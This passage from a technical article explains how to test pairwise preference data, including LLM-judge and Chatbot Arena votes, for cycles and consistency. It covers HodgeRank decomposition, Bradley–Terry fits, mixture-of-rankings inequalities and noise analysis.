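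Jiang and colleagues divide the cyclic part further into one part that circulates around triangles and another that circulates only around longer loops. With equal weights, the triangle part is a sum of constant flows, each around one triangle of compared pairs. The longer-loop part, which they call harmonic, sums to zero around every triangle and still balances at every option. The log odds split uniquely into these two parts and the non-cyclic part, and all three are orthogonal to each other.

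The ring of four has no triangles, so its cyclic part belongs entirely to a longer loop. Suppose judges also compare A with C, and A wins with log odds 0.6, exactly the difference between their scores. The scores stay the same, and the remainder is still 0.5 on each edge of the ring, with 0 on the new edge. But the remainder is now the sum of two triangle flows of 0.5, one from A to B to C and back to A, and the other from A to C to D and back to A. They cancel between A and C because they run in opposite directions there. The longer-loop part is now zero, although the four original results have not changed.

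Adding a fifth option can leave a longer-loop part in place. In this example, judges no longer compare A with C, but they compare a new option E with A and B. Suppose B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with log odds of 0.6, A beats B with 0.4, and A beats E and E beats B with 0.2 each. The triangle of A, B and E passes exactly, since 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and the log odds of wins and losses balance at every option. These log odds therefore have no score part and no triangle part. But the full loop from A through B, C and D back to A adds up to 2.2, whether it goes from A to B directly or through E. Jiang and colleagues give a similar example with six options that is consistent on every triangle but not around the loop of all six.

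They suggest that if most of the inconsistency is in the triangle part rather than the longer-loop part, the ranking may be unreliable for options that are close together but reliable for options far apart. For example, diners might disagree about the order of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about the order of caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. This is only a rough guide, because when judges have compared every pair, the longer-loop part is always zero, even if the contradictions involve options at opposite ends of the ranking. In the ring example, one extra comparison turned a longer-loop inconsistency into a triangle inconsistency, but the scores fit just as poorly.

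The split also doesn't identify which triangles are responsible for the cyclic part. Singh and Davidov show that a flow around the triangle BCD equals the flow around ABC plus the flow around ACD minus the flow around ABD. They therefore look for the smallest set of triangles that accounts for the cyclic part, but there can be more than one such set. According to Jiang and colleagues, computing the scores for n options requires on the order of n³ operations, while computing the triangle part can require on the order of n⁹ when the graph is dense.

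### Cyclic parts without preference cycles

In the ring example, the cyclic part makes up nearly half of the sum of squares, but the ranking ABCD still fits the majorities because A's 0.9 lead over D in the score part exceeds the 0.5 in D's favour in the cyclic part. If the score gaps were half as large, A's lead in the score part would be 0.45, so D would narrowly beat A and the majorities would form a cycle.

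Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, had earlier found the same relationship in elections, using majority margins instead of log odds. He split the margins between three candidates into a cyclic part and a part that depends on their Borda counts. A preference cycle appears only when the cyclic part is large enough compared with the differences in Borda count.

Even a single voter's ranking has a cyclic part on this scale. A voter who ranks the candidates ABC contributes +1 to A over B, +1 to B over C and −1 to C over A. These add up to 1, so the cyclic part is 1/3 on each edge, leaving a score part of 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3. Condorcet's three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB. When we add their contributions, the score parts cancel and the cyclic parts add up to 1 on every edge. Zwicker describes each vote as a cycle hidden by a mask, which here is the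 score part.

A test for Bradley–Terry scores has to sum the log odds around each cycle and check whether the total is zero. Coding each win as +1 and each loss as −1 does not work, because a triangle's sum is then 1 or −1 if a ranking fits and 3 or −3 if the results are cyclic, so it is never zero.

### When triangle tests suffice for scores

Jiang and colleagues prove that triangle tests are enough to show that consistent scores exist if the comparison graph has no holes once every triangle of compared pairs is filled in. Every loop's cycle sum can then be calculated by adding and subtracting triangle sums. A computer can check this condition without using the outcomes, because it holds exactly when the number of linearly independent triangles equals the number of independent loops.

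Checking triangles is enough if judges have compared some option H with all the others. Each edge of a loop that avoids H forms a triangle with H. When the cycle sums of these triangles are added, each comparison with H appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving the sum around the loop. If every triangle sums to zero, so does the loop. In a ring of four options with log odds of 0.5 on each edge, the four triangles with H add up to 2.0 whatever H's results are, so at least one has a nonzero sum. A developer who compares every answer with one reference answer, and then adds any other comparisons, can therefore test whether scores fit all the comparisons exactly by checking only triangles.

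The same design was not enough for the ordinal test, because H could beat every member of a cyclic ring without creating a cyclic triangle. Jiang and colleagues note that their theorem has no counterpart for rankings. The directions of wins can't be added and subtracted across neighbouring triangles the way log odds can.

| Comparison graph | Independent loops | Independent triangles | Triangles suffice for scores | Triangles suffice for a ranking, without ties |
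|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of four | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| Ring of four, plus E compared with A and B | 2 | 1 | no | no |
| Ring of four, plus H compared with all four | 4 | 4 | yes | no |
| Ring of four, plus A compared with C | 2 | 2 | yes | yes |
| Four options, all six pairs | 3 | 3 | yes | yes |

If every pair has been compared, any option can serve as H. For ten options, it is enough to test the 36 triangles that contain one chosen option. If those are consistent, the other 84 are too.

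Incomplete ratings can also produce an almost complete comparison graph. The film ratings that Netflix released for a prediction contest were missing more than 99% of the possible ratings. But one viewer who rated both films in a pair is enough to connect them, and Jiang and colleagues report that fewer than 0.22% of the pairs had no such viewer. They argue that this graph very probably has no holes, if a result about random graphs applies to it.

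### Strong stochastic transitivity

Between fitting a ranking and fitting Bradley–Terry scores there is an intermediate condition, strong stochastic transitivity. It requires that, for all options x, y and z, if P(x over y) and P(y over z) are both at least 1/2, then

$$P(x \text{ over } z) \ge \max\{P(x \text{ over } y),\ P(y \text{ over } z)\}.$$

When P(x over y) and P(y over z) are both at least 1/2, weak stochastic transitivity requires only that P(x over z) also be at least 1/2. Bradley–Terry scores imply the strong condition, because x's lead over z is the sum of x's lead over y and y's lead over z. Both leads are zero or more, so the sum is at least as large as either. Any other model in which a larger score gap means a higher chance of winning also implies the strong condition.

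Equivalently, if x beats or ties with y, then x does at least as well as y against every other option. The earlier example with 60%, 60% and 55% violates this because A beats B, but B beats C more often than A does.

Singh and Davidov use three options to show that some of the conditions can hold when others fail. Suppose A's score is α above B's, and B's is α above C's. A cyclic part then adds β to the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. If β is positive, no Bradley–Terry scores fit, whatever α is. The ranking ABC agrees with every majority, with no ties, if α is more than β/2, and strong stochastic transitivity holds if α is at least 2β. In the table, β is always 0.2, so every row has the same cycle sum of 0.6.

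| Score gap α | P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | A ranking fits | Strong stochastic transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56.2% | 56.2% | 47.5% | no | no |
| 0.2 | 59.9% | 59.9% | 55.0% | yes | no |
| 0.6 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | yes | yes |

For Bradley–Terry scores to fit the last row, A would have to beat C about 83% of the time.

Strong stochastic transitivity is useful when you need more than an order but don't trust the logistic formula. It requires win rates against any common opponent to follow the ranking, without specifying how large the differences should be. But it applies to three options at a time, and checking it requires all three comparisons between them. In the ring of four, judges haven't made all three comparisons for any set of three options, so the results cannot violate the condition directly, even if they form a preference cycle.

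## Whether a population of consistent judges could have produced the comparisons

A preference cycle in the majorities rules out a single ranking, but every judge may still be consistent, as with Condorcet's three voters. The judges could all be consistent if and only if some mixture of rankings gives the observed probabilities. As before, we first assume that the probabilities are exact.

### The triangle and loop inequalities

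As in the earlier example with three probabilities of 0.7, a judge with a ranking can accept at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Averaging over the population gives the triangle inequality:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) + P(C \text{ over } A) \le 2.$$

The same argument applies in the other direction around the triangle, so the sum must also be at least 1. Psychologists often write the upper bound of 2 as P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1, which is equivalent because P(C over A) = 1 − P(A over C).

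If k options are arranged in a loop, a judge with a ranking must reject at least one of the k statements that each option is better than the next. In a population of such judges, the probabilities of these statements therefore add up to at most k − 1, in either direction around the loop. This limit is harder to violate on longer loops. If the probabilities are equal, they must exceed 2/3 to violate it on a loop of three, and 9/10 on a loop of ten.

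For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each 70% of the time. The majorities form a cycle, but a mixture of rankings can still produce these probabilities. They add up to 2.8, and the probabilities in the reverse direction add up to 1.2, so both sums are within the limit of 3. When the comparisons form a single loop, meeting the limit in both directions guarantees that such a mixture exists. The only outcomes that no ranking fits are the two in which all the wins point the same way round the loop, and the two inequalities exclude exactly the probabilities that would require those outcomes.

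A mixture of rankings also restricts the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If the judges in this example compare A with C, the triangle ABC limits C to winning at most 60% of the time, and the triangle ACD limits A to at most 60%. A result outside 40% to 60% would show that no population of consistent judges produced all five probabilities.

Adding the inequalities for those two triangles gives the inequality for the loop of four, because P(A over C) and P(C over A) add up to 1. When judges have compared every pair, the triangle inequalities therefore imply all the loop inequalities. When pairs are missing, a shortest-path algorithm can check all the loops without listing them. Each step from i to j has length P(j over i), the probability that a judge rejects "i over j". The loop inequalities hold exactly when no directed loop is shorter than 1.

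### The linear ordering polytope

For three options, we can plot the probabilities of A over B, B over C and C over A as a point in a cube. Each of the six rankings is a corner of the cube, since a single ranking makes every probability 0 or 1. A mixture of rankings is a weighted average of these corners. The other two corners are the preference cycles, and the triangle inequalities cut them off. The remaining solid contains every set of probabilities that a population of consistent judges can produce.

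A mixture of rankings fits two-thirds of the cube by volume. It fits five-sixths of the points whose majorities agree with a ranking and one-sixth of those whose majorities form a cycle. The majorities therefore help indicate whether consistent judges could have produced the data, but they don't settle the question either way.

The linear ordering polytope for n options is a solid with one corner for each of the n! rankings, and each point in it has one coordinate for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Each flat face, or facet, corresponds to an inequality that the probabilities must satisfy. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) reports that, for up to five options, the triangle inequalities and the requirement that each probability lie between 0 and 1 describe the polytope completely.

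With six options, they are no longer enough. Call the options A, B, C, X, Y and Z, and suppose that:

- X always beats B and C, Y always beats A and C, and Z always beats A and B;
- A beats X, B beats Y and C beats Z half the time each;
- every other pair is evenly matched.

All the triangle inequalities hold, since no triangle has a sum above 2 in either direction. But a judge who places A above X cannot also place B above Y. X always beats B and Y always beats A, so her ranking would have to run from A to X to B to Y and back to A. The same reasoning applies to the other pairs of upsets, so each judge's ranking can contain at most one of the three. The probabilities of the three upsets should therefore add up to at most 1, but they add up to 1.5, so no population of consistent judges can produce these results.

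The contradiction uses only the nine comparisons between ABC and XYZ, which form a graph that cannot be drawn on a flat sheet without two edges crossing. If a comparison graph can be drawn without crossings, the loop inequalities guarantee that a mixture exists. This follows from a theorem about directed graphs that Cláudio Lucchesi and Daniel Younger published in 1978. The inequalities can also be sufficient when a crossing is unavoidable. The graph of all ten pairs of five options needs a crossing, yet the triangle inequalities suffice there.

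A full list of inequalities quickly becomes impractical as the number of options grows. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017), in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, knew of no complete list for more than seven options. For eight options, the polytope has 40,320 corners and at least 488,602,996 facets. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) considers only inequalities with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, and even with this restriction it describes the linear ordering polytope as out of reach.

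Each inequality limits a weighted sum of the probabilities to the highest total that any one ranking achieves. The difficulty is in finding that total, which is the linear ordering problem. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in every large case.

A computer can avoid the list of inequalities by searching for the mixture directly, but assigning a weight to every ranking requires n! unknowns. Davis-Stober and colleagues reduce this number by treating the mixture as a flow through a network. For rankings, we can use a network with one point for each set of options already ranked and an arrow for each option that could come next. Every path from the empty set to the full set is a ranking, and P(i over j) is the total flow on arrows that add i while j is still missing. The network has 1,024 arrows for eight options and more than ten million for 20, so the method can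 handle more options, but the number of unknowns still grows exponentially.

Checking the loop inequalities first is therefore sensible for a large dataset. One violation rules out a population of consistent judges. If there are no violations, such a population may still be impossible, unless there are at most five options or the graph has no crossings.

### Experiments on individual people

The same mathematics applies to one person whose ranking changes from one occasion to another. Tversky's experiments of 1969 are the best-known attempt to show that some people's preferences really are cyclic. His main experiment used five gambles:

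| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Neighbouring gambles differ by 1/24 in the chance of winning, about four percentage points. Tversky suggested that people might ignore such a small difference and choose the larger prize, but choose the better chance when the difference is large. Under this rule, called a lexicographic semiorder, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats E, but E beats A. Participants chose between the gambles in each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other choices in between, and could not express indifference.

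Tversky tested the choices for weak stochastic transitivity. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (2007), Birnbaum and Gutierrez explain that his conclusion remained controversial because his statistical analysis did not allow participants to have different true preference orders.

Regenwetter and colleagues instead tested whether a mixture of rankings could explain each person's choices. Five gambles form ten triangles, each giving two inequalities, so a complete test needs only 20. The team reanalysed data from Tversky and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and ran a new experiment with five options per set. Violations were no more common than the roughly 5% that their statistical test would produce by chance.

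They also criticize the common practice of counting cycles to measure how inconsistent a person is. Suppose someone prefers the larger of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. Preferring 0 over 2 creates one cyclic triangle, while preferring 0 over 101 creates 100. In both cases, reversing that one preference would restore the ranking.

*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* uses the same approach to study people with damage to a part of the frontal lobe involved in decision-making. The participants chose between five items in each category, comparing every pair 15 times. Their choices varied but remained compatible with rankings that changed.

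Other researchers still find patterns like Tversky's. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of his task and fit a model in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time. The model fits most individuals well, and many of them violate weak stochastic transitivity as it predicts. These results are compatible with those of Regenwetter and colleagues, because a mixture of rankings can also violate weak stochastic transitivity. But the model offers another explanation for the same choices, and a test of the triangle inequalities cannot distinguish the two.

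### What the pairwise proportions leave out

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence against transitivity is weak but disputes the method. He imagines a person who answers all three questions about A, B and C once in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 she makes the opposite choices. Her answers form a cycle in every round, but the three proportions add up to only 1.98, so they satisfy the triangle inequality. A person who alternates evenly between Condorcet's three rankings would give nearly the same proportions.

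Proportions that pass the test could therefore have come from consistent judgments, but they may not have. Birnbaum recommends looking at the pattern of answers within each round. This is no longer possible for Tversky's experiment, because the surviving data do not include those patterns. A preference dataset that stores only the proportion of wins for each pair has the same limitation, even if several annotators judged all the pairs.

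Patterns of answers can mislead too, depending on how long a person keeps a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues assume that a person's choices are independent, as if she drew a new ranking before every question. Someone who draws from Condorcet's three rankings in this way will choose A over B, B over C and C over A in 8/27 of rounds, about 30%, even though each answer follows a ranking. Birnbaum thinks it more plausible that a person keeps the same preferences throughout a round and sometimes answers by mistake. Asking the same question twice in a round then gives an estimate of the error rate, because a person who errs with probability e each time will give two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e).

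In another of Birnbaum's invented datasets, the proportions from 200 rounds satisfy the triangle inequality, but one cyclic pattern appears 71 times. A model that assumes independent choices does not fit the patterns. A model fits well if it assumes that the person truly has the cyclic preference in about two-thirds of rounds and the ranking ACB in the rest, with error rates of around 20%. The best model without cyclic preferences fits much worse. Birnbaum argues that real data also fit independent errors better than independent choices, so researchers should test whether choices are independent before they test transitivity.

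### Tests on language models

Researchers can read a language model's choice probabilities directly, so they don't need to estimate them from repeated trials. Song and colleagues gave Tversky's gambles and similar sets to 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. They used five sets of gambles and six ways of writing the questions, which gave 30 tests per model. They averaged the results over both orders of presentation. A model passed a test only if all ten triangles satisfied the inequalities.

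The models passed an average of 25.2 of the 30 tests at a temperature of 0.2 and 28.1 at a temperature of 2.0. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and raising it moves the probabilities towards 50%. Song and colleagues point out that this shift probably explains the improvement, because a judge who tosses a coin for every pair always passes. Gemma 3 27B, however, passed only five or six tests at any temperature.

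When Song and colleagues gave each of 12 models a record of its ten most recent choices, the models became less consistent, and the average number of tests passed fell from 26.4 to 16.7. The order of the questions also mattered, with one model passing anywhere from none to all 30 tests depending on the order. A developer who uses a language model as a judge might therefore get more consistent comparisons by presenting each one in a fresh context. However, the models in this study were choosing between gambles, and the leading commercial models were excluded.

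At a temperature of 1.0, 330 of the 6,000 triangles contained majority cycles. Of these, 222 ran in the direction Tversky's rule predicts and 108 ran the opposite way. Song and colleagues report that the models violated transitivity far more often than people did on the same gambles.

### How likely cycles are when judges have random rankings

Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the majorities of a group of labelers form a cycle. They assume that at least three labelers independently draw strict rankings of n responses, where n is at least three. If every ranking is equally likely, then

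$$P(\text{preference cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants that do not depend on the number of labelers. The probability therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The same bound holds for rankings from the Luce model if every response's weight lies between two fixed positive limits, but the constants then depend on those limits and on the number of labelers.

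A simple argument shows why more responses make a cycle more likely. With three labelers and three responses, there are 6³ = 216 equally likely combinations of rankings, and 12 of them produce a cycle. Now divide a larger set of responses into separate groups of three. In a uniformly random ranking, the orders within these groups are independent, so each group gives another 1 in 18 chance of a cycle. This gives the following minimum probabilities for three labelers:

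| Responses | Separate groups of three | Minimum probability of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5.6% |
| 9 | 3 | 15.8% |
| 30 | 10 | 43.5% |
| 100 | 33 | 84.8% |

If all rankings are equally likely, adding labelers does not make a cycle less likely. With three responses, the probability of a cycle rises from 5.6% for three labelers to about 8.8% for a very large odd number. Liu and colleagues give about 6% for three responses, but they assume instead that every way of dividing the population among the six rankings is equally likely.

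More labelers do make cycles less likely when some responses are better than others. Suppose that A, B and C have Luce weights of 4, 2 and 1, so A beats B two times in three, and B beats C equally often. The majorities of three labelers then form a cycle only about 2.5% of the time. As the number of labelers grows, their majorities approach those of the population they come from, and the probability of a cycle falls to zero.

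A population that follows the Luce model has no preference cycles, because Bradley–Terry scores fit it exactly. The cycles in the theorem arise because the majorities in a limited panel of labelers can differ from those in the wider population, and another panel would produce different cycles. When all rankings are equally likely, every pair is tied in the population, so chance alone determines the panel's majorities. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model will almost certainly fail to represent human preferences when there are many responses. This is correct if the goal is to reproduce every majority of a particular panel, but the theorem doesn't show that the wider population's preferences are cyclic.

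Real annotators agree more often than people with uniformly random rankings, who would agree on half of all pairs. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The Luce model can produce this level of agreement if its weights are unequal. If the majority were equally large on every pair, it would have to include about 84% of labelers to produce it.

The Luce model also assumes that all labelers draw from the same distribution, which is harder to justify. Annotators may belong to groups with different tastes, and three equal groups with Condorcet's rankings would produce a cycle whatever their size. The theorem may therefore overestimate the problem when annotators mostly agree and underestimate it when they are divided into groups. The simulations by Liu and colleagues cannot resolve this, because they also draw rankings from the Luce model.

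### Single-peaked preferences

A majority cycle cannot occur if all the judges' preferences are single-peaked along the same ordering of the options, such as answers ordered from shortest to longest. A judge's preferences are single-peaked if she has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it on either side. Different judges can have different favourites. Duncan Black analysed this condition in 1948.

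Suppose B lies between A and C on the line. No judge ranks B last, so the possible rankings are ABC, BAC, BCA and CBA. Only the first places A above B, the first two place A above C, and the first three place B above C. It follows that

$$P(A \text{ over } B) \le P(A \text{ over } C) \le P(B \text{ over } C).$$

If a majority prefers A to B, majorities must also prefer A to C and B to C, which rules out a cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A. The opposite cycle would need majorities for C over B and A over C, but a majority for A over C implies one for B over C. When there are no ties, some ranking agrees with all the majorities if no three options form a cycle.

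Even if every judge is consistent, Bradley–Terry scores may not fit the combined comparisons. Suppose that 55 of 100 judges rank three answers ABC from best to worst, 10 rank them BCA and 35 rank them CBA. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 65% of the time, and A beats C 55% of the time. The ranking ABC agrees with the majority in each pair, but Bradley–Terry scores that matched the first two percentages would predict that A beats C about 69% of the time.

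Single-peaked preferences are plausible if annotators disagree mainly about one quality, such as length or level of detail. They are less plausible if some annotators care most about accuracy and others about tone, because the answers then have no common order. With three options, anyone who knows the order along the line can check the condition by comparing the three probabilities. With ten options, only 512 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings are single-peaked along a given line, so the condition strongly restricts how people may disagree.

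### Finding which judges disagree

If a dataset records who made each judgment, one can also look for conflicts between particular judges. Sargsyan's *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts* (2026) proposes a method for combining rankings from sources that have each seen only some of the options. In its graph, each point is a source, and an edge joins two sources that have options in common and should agree about them. An edge is in conflict if its two sources rank their shared options differently. Sargsyan calls the set of conflicting edges the obstruction locus and their number the incompatibility index.

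For Condorcet's three voters, all three edges are in conflict. If we add a fourth voter who agrees with the first, five of the six edges are in conflict, and the method correctly identifies the pair that agrees. HodgeRank instead locates inconsistency between options and does not track which judges produced it.

The index measures disagreement between voters, which can occur without a cycle in the majorities. If three voters rank the options ABC, ACB and BAC, every pair of voters disagrees, so the index is again 3. But the majorities form no cycle, because they all agree with the ranking ABC. The method therefore cannot identify which voters are responsible for a majority cycle. Sargsyan designed it for cases where the sources ought to agree, and says it is not meant to settle contests between voters who may legitimately disagree. In a simulated committee of 50 voters with eight options,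 174 of the 179 edges were in conflict.

A low index can also be misleading. Suppose one source has seen only A and B and prefers A, another has seen only B and C and prefers B, and a third has seen only A and C and prefers C. Any two sources share just one option, so no edge is in conflict, but no ranking fits all three judgments. Sargsyan handles this case with a second test, which merges all the sources' judgments into one win graph and looks for a directed cycle, as topological sorting does.

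The second test is more useful when each annotator has judged only one pair of responses. Two annotators then share at least two options only if they judged the same pair, so the incompatibility index can detect opposite labels on that pair but not a cycle across different pairs.

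## How to tell real cycles from noise

Nobody knows the underlying probabilities exactly. Most pairs in a preference dataset have only a few labels, and many have one, so a preference cycle can appear because one or two labels don't match what the judges usually prefer. Here, a cycle is real if it would remain in the majority preferences however many more labels the judges gave. Knowing how often noise alone produces cycles helps to recognise a real one.

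### What noise alone produces

Suppose the true ranking is ABC, and each of the three comparisons independently contradicts it with probability e. If only the comparison between A and C goes wrong, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This has probability e(1 − e)². If the other two comparisons go wrong instead, the cycle runs in the opposite direction, with probability e²(1 − e). In total,

$$P(\text{cycle}) = e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e).$$

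A judge who is right 90% of the time produces a cycle in 9% of sets of three items, and a judge who tosses a coin produces one in 25%.

Larger sets of options produce many more cycles. Four options form six pairs, so deciding each pair by a coin flip has 64 possible outcomes. Only 24 of them match a ranking, and the other 40 contain a cycle. The table gives the chance of at least one cycle when a judge compares every pair once.

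| Options | Pairs | Coin flips | Each comparison right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 25% | 9% |
| 4 | 6 | 62.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 10 | 88% | 45% |
| 6 | 15 | 98% | 63% |
| 10 | 45 | over 99.9% | 98% |

A cycle somewhere among ten options is therefore almost no evidence against a ranking. Comparing the cycle rates of two datasets also makes little sense unless both use option sets of the same size.

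Real judges make more mistakes on close pairs than on easy ones, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If A beats B and B beats C two times in three, and A beats C four times in five, one round of independent labels produces a cycle 17.8% of the time, equally often in each direction. This even split holds for any Bradley–Terry scores, because

$$\frac{P(\text{cycle in one direction})}{P(\text{cycle in the other})} = \exp(\text{cycle sum}),$$

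and the cycle sum is zero. The two probabilities multiply to the product of p(1 − p) over the three pairs, which is at most 1/64. If they are equal, neither can exceed 1/8, so a triangle that follows the Bradley–Terry model comes out cyclic at most a quarter of the time.

The judge with a constant error rate of 10% does not fit this model. Her cycles run in one direction nine times as often as in the other, so the cycle sum is log 9, even though the ranking ABC agrees with the majority of her judgments on every pair. When we test whether scores fit the data, noise around a ranking can therefore look like a real violation.

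### Circular triads and the coefficient of consistence

In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed measuring a judge's consistency by the number of cyclic triangles, which they called circular triads. When a judge has compared every pair without ties, this number, d, follows from each option's number of wins, by the formula given earlier. The largest possible value for n options is

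$$d_{\max} = \frac{n^3-n}{24}\ \text{ for odd } n, \qquad d_{\max} = \frac{n^3-4n}{24}\ \text{ for even } n,$$

and the coefficient of consistence is ζ = 1 − d/d_max. It equals 1 when a ranking fits all the results and 0 when there are as many cyclic triangles as possible.

Suppose a judge of five options follows the ranking ABCDE on nine of the ten pairs but prefers E to A. A and B then have three wins each, C has two, and D and E have one each. Of the ten triangles, 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 contain an option that beat both of the others. The other three are cyclic, so d = 3. Each contains A, E and one of B, C and D. The maximum d for five options is 5, so ζ = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

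Coin flips would give an average of 2.5 cyclic triangles and a coefficient of 0.5. The judge scores worse than chance, even though 90% of her answers follow one ranking. If she had instead preferred B to A, her coefficient would be 1, because the ranking BACDE would fit all her answers. The measure thus gives more weight to a reversal between distant options than to one between neighbours, a weakness that Regenwetter and colleagues criticize in cycle counts generally.

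A perfect coefficient can also occur by chance. A judge who decides each pair among five options by coin flip will produce choices that fit some ranking 12% of the time, so even a perfect result from one round of comparisons cannot rule out guessing at the usual 5% level. With six options the chance falls to 2.2%, which is low enough to rule it out at that level.

Even when guesswork has been ruled out, a good judge may produce a few cycles, and one round of answers looks the same whether the judge chose E over A by mistake or from a stable preference. Singh and Davidov describe the coefficient and later measures as mainly diagnostic, because they do not recover the cyclic structure behind the data.

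### Repeating the comparisons

To tell real cycles from those caused by slips, judges have to repeat each comparison. The table shows how often the majority preferences among three items form a cycle for different numbers of independent labels per pair. In the third column, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 70%.

| Labels per pair | A ranking, each label right 90% of the time | A real cycle of 70% majorities | Three equal options |
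|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 37% | 25% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 49% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 59% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 73% | 25% |
| 25 | under 0.01% | 95% | 25% |

With more labels, cycles caused by mistakes become rarer and real cycles appear more reliably. Three equal options still produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but its direction varies randomly between batches of labels. The same happens with nearly equal options until there are enough labels to separate them. Distinguishing a 60% majority from a tie takes about 100 labels, and a 52% majority takes about 2,400.

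Majorities discard information about how large each win was, so cycle sums are better for testing whether scores can explain the judgments. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.55, the cycle sum is 0.61. With 100 labels per pair, its standard error is 0.35, so a sum of that size could be due to chance. About 260 labels per pair would give an 80% chance of detecting that the sum isn't zero at the 5% level. Any preference cycle in this example would disappear with enough labels, because the true majorities fit the ranking ABC.

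Another approach is to repeat whole rounds and count how often a triangle is cyclic. If some ranking fits the underlying majorities, independent labels produce a cycle in at most half of the rounds. The rate reaches half when A always beats B, B always beats C, and A and C each win half the time. A triangle that is cyclic in clearly more than half of many rounds is a real cycle. A rate between a quarter and a half rules out Bradley–Terry scores but not a ranking.

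Repeated labels help distinguish real cycles from noise only if they are independent. Someone who remembers her earlier answer may repeat a mistake. An AI judge with its temperature set to 0 gives nearly the same answer every time, so its mistakes can look like stable preferences. If it favours whichever response comes first, repeating the question with the responses in the same order preserves that bias.

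New annotators provide more independent labels, but they also have different preferences. A cycle that persists when comparisons are repeated may therefore come from combining different people's rankings, as with Condorcet's three voters, rather than from any individual's cyclic preference.

### How loops affect a test's power

A test's power is its chance of detecting a violation that exists. Any consistency test has zero power on a comparison graph that is a tree, because it has no loops. The same applies to any edge of a larger graph that lies on no loop, and adding labels to that edge does not help.

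Power also depends on loop length. Suppose the log odds on one pair differ by 0.5 from what the scores imply, and all the pairs are roughly even. On a loop of k pairs with n labels each, the cycle sum is 0.5 and its standard error is about $2\sqrt{k/n}$. Detecting the violation with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 380 labels per pair on a triangle and 1,250 on a loop of ten, or roughly 1,100 and 12,500 labels in total. The longer loop needs more labels per pair because every pair adds noise while only one contributes to the violation. Long loops are less of a problem when the violation is spread evenly, because the cycle sum then grows in proportion to the loop's length, while its standard error grows only with the square root of the length.

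One can test many loops together by comparing the best Bradley–Terry fit with a model that gives every pair its own probability. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference in their log-likelihoods. If Bradley–Terry scores exist and each pair has plenty of labels, this statistic averages about one per independent loop. With 43 loops, detecting a violation that affects only one of them takes roughly three and a half times as many labels as testing that loop alone. However, the single-loop test requires choosing the loop before seeing the results.

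Luce's axiom extends the Bradley–Terry rule to choices among more than two options. It requires that the odds between two options not depend on what else is available. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 paper by Arjun Seshadri and Johan Ugander for the claim that general tests of the axiom need very large samples. Bakshi and colleagues avoid a fully general test by deciding in advance which pairs are likely to violate the axiom.

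### Xing's test of Chatbot Arena votes

Xing tested whether any set of scores could have produced the votes in a public Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes on 64 language models. Xing dropped the ties (31% of the votes) and kept only pairs with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected part of the remaining graph had 32 models, 74 pairs, 15,001 votes and 43 independent loops. Xing added half a win to each side of every pair to keep the log odds finite.

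The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the weighted sum of squares of the log odds. To find out how much of this was noise, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores and used them to simulate new votes, with the same number of votes on each pair as in the real data. In 2,000 simulations, the cyclic share averaged 2.5%, and 95% of the values were below 3.5%. The probability of a simulated share of at least 4.2% was 0.008. A likelihood-ratio test gave nearly the same result (70.6 for 43 loops, p = 0.007).

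The misfit is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per vote compared with the observed proportions. Part of that loss is noise, and a rough correction reduces it to 0.0013 bits, about the same loss as predicting 50% for a pair whose true win rate is 52%. The largest triangle sum Xing found was about three standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable among so many triangles.

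The result held when Xing changed the minimum number of votes per pair to 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). It was weaker when each tie counted as half a win for both models. On the same 74 pairs, p rose to 0.06, and the result was not significant with a lower minimum that admitted sparsely compared pairs. Xing suggests that many uninformative labels dilute the cyclic part. A reader who thinks ties belong in the data could reasonably consider the evidence borderline.

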